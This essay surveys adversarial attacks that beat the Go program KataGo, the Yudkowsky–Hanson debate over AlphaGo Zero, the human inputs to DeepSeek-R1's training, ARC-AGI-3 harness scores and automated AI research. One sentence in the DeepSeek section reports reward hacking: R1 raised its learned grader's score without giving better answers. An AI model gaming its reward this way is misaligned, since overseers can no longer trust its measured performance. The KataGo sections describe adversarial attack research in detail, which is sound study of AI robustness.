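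This attack was also easy to stop. It no longer worked once KataGo searched at least 32 positions per move. The attack also failed in every game after the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

The researchers then trained a new attacker against this patched version of KataGo. The attacker's network started with random values and had only 6 blocks, compared with KataGo's 40. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from the games, and trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. Anyone who can run KataGo can do this without access to the values inside the network.

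A randomly initialized attacker would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers started training it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They switched to stronger versions as the attacker improved, then gradually increased the strongest version's search to 131,072 visits (simulations) per move.

The attacker trained on about a million games, under 2% of the number KataGo had played. Wang and colleagues estimate that this took 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% because it uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation.

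| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's usual strength | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Weak professional | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Well above the best people | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Higher still | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Higher still | 72% | 50 |

These results are for KataGo without the patch. With it, KataGo did about the same at 4,096 visits, losing 95.7% of the games. The last two win rates are less precise because they come from only 50 games each, and they could be off by 10 points or more. More search clearly helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

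### How the trap works

The attacker wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. From the centre outwards, the finished trap has three layers:

*attacker's small inner group → KataGo's ring → attacker's surrounding stones*

A game against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move shows how it develops:

1. The attacker opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is already over 90%.
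2. At move 20, the attacker starts building a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually join up into a ring.
3. From move 74, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring, taking more than 100 moves to do so.
4. KataGo can still save the ring with simple moves that someone who has played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere.
5. At move 189, the attacker closes the trap. KataGo can no longer save the ring, and it loses the game.

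In games like this, KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game. It often collapses just one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. Information spreads through the network from each point to its neighbours, so it can travel all the way round a ring and back to where it started. If the network doesn't distinguish liberties it has already counted from new ones, it will greatly overestimate how safe the ring is.

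Wang and colleagues found good evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake. They built a position by hand, then swapped the colours of a few stones to break the ring without changing any group's liberties or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This fits Wu's explanation but doesn't prove that double counting is the mechanism.

KataGo's input marks groups with three liberties or fewer, but this information probably comes too late. In a sample of games that KataGo lost despite using a lot of search, its last chance to save itself came an average of about eight moves before the capture. The search relies on the same mistaken network until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

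### Other programs and human attackers

The same attacker, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can use the trick more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, then the strongest available on the KGS Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate.

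The attacker is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The public also played it on KGS, where it earned a novice's ranking over more than 2,300 games. No single Elo rating can describe these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacker.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody outside the company could try the attack on it. Wang and colleagues report that another team had trained attackers against a replica of AlphaZero. The attackers won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. AlphaGo Zero learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, so it probably had exploitable weaknesses too.

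### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began to train KataGo against the trap in December 2022. He started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings, and later added more. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but attackers trained further against the updated program could beat it again. One of them found a different weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and a rule against repetition then stops it from recapturing. Wu added examples of the new attacks, and those attacks mostly stopped working, but Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that used a larger ring.

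They also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024) compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case convolution was causing the weakness. They trained this program from scratch and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move.

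| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against a new attacker | Attacker's training computation, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Lost 3% to the previous ring attacker at 4,096 visits | Lost 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually beat all of them, given some search | Lost 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
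| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The attacker used against the transformer seems to need a lot of compute because its total includes training the original attacker. Adapting that original to beat the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, less than the 563 that the transformer program needed. The transformer's losses show that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness, although a much larger transformer might do better.

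The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, new attackers won games against every defence, and most of the reliable attacks still used rings.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it still had the weakness. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original 97% result, which is for a network from 2022. It is unclear whether the current networks have the same weakness.

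### Does KataGo lack something that beginners understand?

KataGo may never have learned a basic concept, how to count a group's liberties. That would explain why training it on some rings left it vulnerable to rings of other shapes. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the differences between these attacks subtle and can defend against all of them about equally easily. They conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature of the game that amateurs easily learn.

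KataGo evaluates ordinary groups well enough to beat professionals, so it is too broad to say that it can't count liberties. It probably lacks a way of evaluating groups that also works when they form a ring. The gift attack doesn't involve rings, so it needs a separate explanation.

A comment on the LessWrong forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises the question of whether KataGo almost has the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or whether attackers will always find something new. The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the successful attacks exploit rings, which suggests a single flaw more than an endless supply, but over a year of training on examples did not remove it.

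The other interpretation is that people have blind spots too, and nobody claimed that these programs were unbeatable. Silver and colleagues based their claim about AlphaGo Zero on ratings and matches, which measure average strength. On this view, if an attacker could play a million games against a professional who forgot each one, it would also find a trap that worked nearly every time. No one can run that experiment. A real professional who lost to the ring trick would watch for it in the next game, but a program that has stopped training can keep losing to it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating programs while attackers are still learning, which would make the contest more like one between people.

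The attacker loses to novices, which fits both interpretations. These losses show that it hasn't found a better way to play Go in general, so its wins don't cast doubt on KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents. But they also make KataGo's mistakes look worse, because the attacker can exploit them without playing well.

Tseng and colleagues propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. A program can meet this standard without playing perfectly, but none of the defended programs does, since even an amateur could avoid their losing mistakes almost every time. We don't know whether human professionals would meet it against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

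These programs are still superhuman in the sense that they would beat the best people in normal games, where both sides are trying to play good Go. But this doesn't mean that they judge every position better than a person would.

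## Was AlphaGo Zero evidence that general AI was near?

AlphaGo Zero probably had blind spots, but it went from random play to superhuman strength in three days. That speed revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They had argued about the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

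Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself until, within weeks or even hours, it was far more capable than anything else in the world. He called this "FOOM". Hanson also expected very fast growth once machines could do most human work, but he thought many systems and companies would share in it. Much of their disagreement was about the importance of a system's architecture, or basic design, relative to its content, the knowledge and skill it has accumulated. Yudkowsky thought a good enough architecture could quickly recreate most of what people know, while Hanson thought a system's capability depended mostly on its content.

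Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating how general AI would arrive, more than when. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that neither of them knew even which decade it would arrive in. So AlphaGo Zero could be good evidence for Yudkowsky's side without being good evidence that general AI was near.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued from four features of the result:

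1. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler architecture than the original AlphaGo, with one network instead of two and no handcrafted features, and it was stronger.
2. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and then played better than the versions that used it.
3. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else, although Hanson expected AI to depend on components from many companies.
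4. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far beyond any of them. No program had redesigned itself along the way.

He concluded that AI can gain ability quickly without accumulated domain knowledge, and even without improving itself. He accepted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but argued that if even a system as general as a person had to progress slowly and separately in each field, a much less general program shouldn't have improved like this.

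He also anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. People had the same rules and board, but they took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days.

DeepMind's experiments support his first point, because the new network design added over 1,000 Elo points even when all the networks learned from the same games. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because giving up human knowledge added at most 327 points, the gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Much of the discarded knowledge was also useful, since AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover it for itself.

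DeepMind's lead also didn't last long, as Facebook and a group of volunteers built superhuman programs from its published papers within about two years. Yudkowsky described AlphaGo Zero as using four TPUs, but training it took more than a thousand. The difference matters because he had claimed in the earlier debate that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

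### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied the next day that computer science had been producing simple, general tools for decades. Programs sort lists faster than any person can, and linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) makes better predictions than people do in many fields, but neither brought general AI close. AlphaGo Zero added another such tool, and Hanson had never claimed that researchers had already found them all.

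He doubted that a few such tools would be enough. Programmers usually solve real problems by combining many simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity of the combination. If a system that can do most jobs in the economy needs the same kind of complexity, then finding another simple tool leaves most of the work undone. He thought the best evidence would come from how complex broad systems are, and the human brain is arguably the only one we have.

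One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than one more tool, because earlier Go programs were complex combinations of tools, and a single learning method had replaced several of their parts and improved the result. The objection is fair, and Hanson's examples of sorting and regression don't answer it. But it shows only that the complexity was unnecessary in Go, where exact rules and a final score supply everything the program needs to learn.

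Hanson also estimated that, at past rates of progress, general AI might take centuries. He asked researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. At the same rate, a subfield that had moved 5% of the way would take 20 / 0.05 = 400 years to cover the whole distance, and one that had moved 10% would take 200. From the answers, he calculated that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a system with broad abilities would probably need longer.

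The method gives very different answers depending on who responds. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied it to several samples:

| Sample | Years to human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | 372 |
| 2016 survey of AI researchers, at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, all responses | 36 |
| 2016 survey, deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 |

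It also assumes a constant rate of progress, although 44% of those who answered the question in Hanson's survey, and 67% in the 2016 survey, thought progress was speeding up. Two specialists in language processing had told Hanson that their field had covered 20% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant rate, that would leave eighty years of work, but about a decade later language models could write fluently on almost any subject.

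Hanson's view has not changed much. When he was asked again after OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020, he gave a median date of about 2150 and was "pretty sure" that general AI would not come within thirty years (*When will computers be smarter than humans?*). He recalled that impressive demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research in 1983, and said that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He pays more attention to the share of the world's income that goes to AI, which was very small. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described evidence that could change his mind, including single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero's network design looks like one of these, though only for a single game.

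### How much should the result have changed anyone's mind?

Suppose that, before October 2017, someone gave a 20% chance to the idea that general AI would come soon and by simple methods. Call this idea "soon". They think a result like AlphaGo Zero was 90% likely to have appeared by then if "soon" is true, and 60% likely if it is false. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

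(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Out of 100 possible worlds, "soon" is true in 20, and the result appears in 18 of those. It also appears in 48 of the 80 worlds where "soon" is false. Someone who sees the result therefore knows they are in one of 66 worlds, and "soon" is true in 18 of them.

The result was very likely if "soon" is true, yet it raised the probability by only seven points, because it was also fairly likely if "soon" is false. Changing that second likelihood changes the answer a great deal:

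| Chance of the result if "soon" is false | Probability of "soon" after the result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |

The first likelihood hardly matters by comparison. Raising it from 90% to 100% moves the answer from 27% to 29%.

Most of the critics were in effect arguing that the second likelihood was high. Kurenkov, in *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, wrote that predictions of imminent general AI based only on AlphaGo's success "can be safely dismissed", since the real world is vastly more complex than Go. He compared the program with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess. Both were expensive systems that large teams had built to play games, and Deep Blue had contributed little to the rest of AI. (He did think that AlphaGo Zero's methods were more general than Deep Blue's and would probably lead further.)

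History also supports a high number. When the first AlphaGo appeared, a commenter in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that the excited argument about it "proves too much", because people could have made the same argument when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess. Those victories came decades ago, and general AI did not follow soon after any of them.

Yudkowsky's remark that progress "should not look like this" on Hanson's view means, in effect, that AlphaGo Zero's result was unlikely if Hanson was right. But Yudkowsky was testing whether simple architectures can produce fast gains, not when general AI would arrive. The result was much less likely if simple architectures can't do this, so it was reasonable to move a good deal towards his view of architecture and very little towards the belief that general AI was near.

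Programs had been beating the best human Go players since March 2016. Anyone who had already taken that into account should have revised their forecast in October 2017 only for what was new, mainly that AlphaGo Zero had learned without human games.

The absence of such results has to count as evidence too. With the numbers in the example, if no such result had appeared by October 2017, the probability of "soon" should have fallen from 20% to about 6%. Hanson's analogy was that a big terrorist attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every day without one is slight evidence that they aren't, and the whole record may show no change. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that ground-breaking results should keep coming if general AI is close, and reports nothing comparable in the two years or more after the match with Lee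 Sedol.

### One point in a pattern

Several readers of Hanson's reply took a position between the two. One counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point, after neural networks' successes at recognising images and playing Atari games. Four independent results that each favoured "soon" by 90 to 60 would raise the probability of "soon" from 20% to about 56%. But these successes weren't independent, because they all relied on the same new technology. They might have been the start of a long trend, or just the easiest uses of a method that had recently become practical.

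The reader who suggested these two explanations also proposed a way to tell them apart. If simple methods were replacing complex ones, AI systems should become steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. Otherwise, developers would have to go back to adding parts and special cases, as they do with ordinary software. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

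Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, noted in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post that the large language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 fitted the same pattern. OpenAI trained a simple, standard transformer with a great deal of computing power, and it beat many specialised programs without being adapted to their tasks. A year later OpenAI got much better results, mainly by making the network bigger. Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 stayed ahead of everyone else for a year or two, which is a real lead but far smaller than FOOM would produce.

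The same models depend on information from people more than AlphaGo Zero did. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out in 2017 that nobody can deduce facts about China from their own experience if they ignore everything they have heard or read, and that a general AI would be in the same position. A Go program can learn everything relevant by playing, but a program that answers questions about China has to get the facts from people.

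*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an assessment of the debate written after GPT-4's release, gives Hanson a slight lead overall. It credits Yudkowsky with dismissing Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had considered promising. It credits Hanson with expecting computing power to matter more than clever algorithms, and improvements to spread easily between projects. On whether content or architecture matters more, it counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky. It counts GPT-4 as some evidence for Hanson, because developers train such models on a significant fraction of everything people have written. Google's paper on PaLM 2, for instance, lists more authors for the data than for the architecture.

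The assessment also counts game-playing programs in Hanson's favour, claiming that those for StarCraft II and Dota 2 both needed human data to get started. This is true of the StarCraft II program, but OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human games. Yudkowsky has since claimed that GPT-3 supports him because it is simple and general, but the assessment found no clear prediction of this from him in a text search of the debate.

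Commenters disputed several of the verdicts. One thought the clearest results so far favored Yudkowsky on general architectures and short timelines, and Hanson on the importance of computing power and of large companies that sell their products to the world. This seems about right. Hanson was also wrong about the route to human-level AI. As Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains, and machine learning has progressed much faster than brain copying.

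The dependence on human text is weaker evidence for slow progress than it may seem. In 2017 Yudkowsky listed the assumptions that Hanson would now need, including that AI systems can't absorb human knowledge quickly. Language models absorb a large part of it within months. Hanson's side can still argue that absorbing what people have written down isn't enough for many kinds of work. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher quoted in Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), observed that developers were paying doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers for particular skills. He took this as a sign that the models still lacked the "critical core of learning" that a general AI must have. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that some researchers had hoped training on tasks with checkable answers would also improve performance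 on tasks without them. It mostly didn't, which led a senior employee at an AI company to lengthen his estimate of how long general AI would take.

By September 2026, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reached a very different conclusion. In a post quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), he wrote that the Singularity (a runaway transformation by AI) had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloaded his own dishwasher, but he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. That summer, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton still argued that change would be gradual unless something like AI improving itself caused a sudden break.

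Even if Aaronson is right, AlphaGo Zero gave readers in 2017 little reason to draw the same conclusion. The systems that changed his mind first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

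## How much of today's leading AI systems is supplied by people?

People supply far more to a leading language model than they supplied to AlphaGo Zero. They contribute at several stages, and models now do part of the work at most of them.

| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Gives the model knowledge and a command of language | Almost entirely people, in the best-documented case |
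| Demonstrations and ratings | Shape the style and helpfulness of its answers | People and models |
| Practice tasks and graders | Give reinforcement learning something to reward | Mostly people |
| Harness | Gives the finished model memory, tools and instructions | Mostly people |
| Choice of goals | Settles what to build and what counts as success | People |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their leading models. The best public evidence on the first three layers comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that described its methods in detail in 2025.

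### A "Zero" that started from human text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the closest thing to AlphaGo Zero among language models. DeepSeek trained it to solve problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic without showing it any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives much the same reason for this as DeepMind did in 2017: a model that copies people's reasoning may never find anything better.

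The training has three steps:

1. The model receives a question and writes 16 answers, each consisting of some reasoning and a final result.
2. A program gives each answer a reward. In mathematics, it checks whether the result matches a reference answer. In programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, is for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places.
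3. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The strength of the push depends on a quantity called the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. If four answers are right and all 16 follow the format, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program checks the final answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

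DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 papers of AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students in which every answer is a number. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the model took a majority vote among 16 answers. The average human contestant does much worse. Over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run.

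But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from random values. That model had already learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, though some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

The method couldn't have worked without this text. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If the model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is about 93%. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.0016%. A network with random values would write gibberish and practically never get a reward. In Go, by contrast, even a game between two random players has a winner.

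DeepSeek says that the web pages and books included a lot of mathematics and code, with the reasoning written out. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. In what DeepSeek calls the "aha moment", the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often and to go back over its own steps. The base model's training data contained many examples of people correcting themselves, so perhaps the model mainly learned when doing so helps. DeepSeek instead presents this as a strategy that the model developed by itself, and nobody rewarded it directly.

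People also intervened during the run, which did not happen in AlphaGo Zero's runs. After 8,200 steps, they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

### Questions, graders and preferences

AlphaGo Zero could generate its own practice, but R1-Zero needed questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, noted that they came from unknown sources. DeepSeek has since described about 80,000 of them, including 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. People had written most of these, along with the reference answers. Some of the logic puzzles came from programs. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. (AlphaProof avoids this problem by working in Lean.)

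The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have absorbed enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Both can be expensive to arrange, so companies will pay for them first where they expect a profit. In 2017, people hoped that AI would no longer need experts to prepare each new task. If the paper is right, experts no longer have to supply a solution to every problem, but someone still has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers.

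R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek brought back demonstrations. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples for rewriting thousands more, and people checked the results.

| Test | R1-Zero | After copying the rewritten examples | Finished R1 |
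|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

Copying the examples made the model better at following instructions but worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the decline to the small number of examples, and more reinforcement learning reversed it. The final R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but much higher on the two tests of general usefulness. In this case, people's demonstrations and preferences mainly made the model more pleasant to use and did little for its mathematics.

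Some of the preferences used to train R1 also came from a machine. DeepSeek had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, judge which of two answers was more helpful, four times for each pair, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a second network on these verdicts to grade R1's answers. DeepSeek used such grades only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with more steps R1 tended to raise its grade without giving better answers. For tasks like writing, which no program can mark reliably, DeepSeek still relied on human annotators and kept reinforcement learning short.

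### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

The next layer is the harness, the software that surrounds a finished model. It gives the model its instructions and any tools, and controls what information the model keeps between steps. The clearest evidence of how much the harness can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do, what the aim is and how to reach it. Each level builds on the ones before. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts. They rely only on ideas that the designers think everyone shares, such as that objects persist and can collide.

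The foundation built the games because its earlier tests had stopped measuring what it wanted. Those tests were puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Each puzzle was unique, to prevent memorisation, but a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar ones and then train on the solutions. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention the colours in the prompt, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the puzzles use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that the new format should require abilities the old one didn't, including exploration, memory and working out a goal.

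The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level, it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

where the human number is roughly the median among people who finished the level. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and there is a limit on the credit for beating the human number.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

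At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, and the best models from OpenAI and xAI scored lower.

The foundation decided at first to publish official scores without any special harness, because it wanted to measure the model and not the ingenuity of the people preparing it. It had paid researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then tried these on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. So strategies supplied by people could greatly improve a model's score on one unfamiliar game and not help on another.

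### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". Both results are for the same 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation keeps from the public and uses to test companies' models.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes as it plays, but the harness discards its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh at each move from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest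 part.

The Provider Adapter carries the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's own products already use both methods. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
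| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline numbers come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model didn't keep redoing its own work.

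TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. Astra scored 34 points more with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. If the model has little private reasoning to keep when set to no effort, much of the gain at that setting must come from a better record of the game. The published scores combine the two features, so they can't show how much each contributes.

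In the Adapter, people supplied a form of memory designed for long tasks in general, so it isn't quite right to say that they supplied the missing 37 points. The Adapter contains nothing about the games, unlike the harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1%, which people had built with particular games in mind. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment ago, so in that respect the Adapter puts the model in a position closer to theirs.

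ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the Standard harness too. It provides everything needed to solve each game, and the foundation thinks a future general AI should manage under those conditions. It is also the only fair way to compare companies. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

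Other harnesses may produce similar jumps. Strands Agents, which makes software for building harnesses, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, a model whose official score is 30.16%. But outsiders can normally test only on the public games, which are easier and which developers can prepare for. The foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months is harder to explain away, because at both dates the models had little more than their own notes to rely on. Some of the rise may come from practice on similar games, which the scores can't show, although the hidden games were deliberately made different from the public ones. With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It still doesn't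 claim that Astra is a general AI, since these games have fixed rules and definite endings.

### Work that models have taken over

AlphaGo Zero's programmers wrote its look-ahead search, but Astra wrote its own when ARC Prize let it run code while it played, in a third harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. People supplied only somewhere to run the code. ARC Prize cautions that PRO-LONG results reflect both the model and its tools, and that the human testers had no such tools.

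People also wrote the formula whose value AlphaGo Zero's training reduces, which measures how far its predictions are from the search results and the outcome of the game. A Google DeepMind team that includes David Silver (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) found a way to discover such a learning rule automatically. Their system, DiscoRL, replaces the formula with a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network starts with random values, so the rule is useless at first. A large population of programs tries to learn games with it. The system then estimates how changing the meta-network would have improved their results, makes that change and repeats the process.

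DeepMind decided in advance that AlphaGo Zero's v should predict the winner. DiscoRL's discovered rule is less constrained, because its programs make extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Some of these predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards.

The researchers developed the rule on 57 Atari games, where it beat earlier rules that people had designed, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked well on two collections of games that had played no part in its discovery, so its success wasn't limited to the games it was developed on. Lehman (2025), in *AI that develops its own algorithms*, stresses that the rule improved with the number of different environments used to find it. People still chose the environments and designed the procedure that improved the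 meta-network. The tests were all in games and simulated worlds, so it's unclear whether the method would help to train a language model.

AI companies report that models are taking over much of their daily work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, and engineers direct and review the work. It could be slightly too low, because some of the remaining code was not typed by a person either.

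Code output doesn't measure how much faster research goes. A typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as without any, which Anthropic suspects is also too high. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has similar doubts. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

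Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a programming task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and nobody outside the company can easily check the result.

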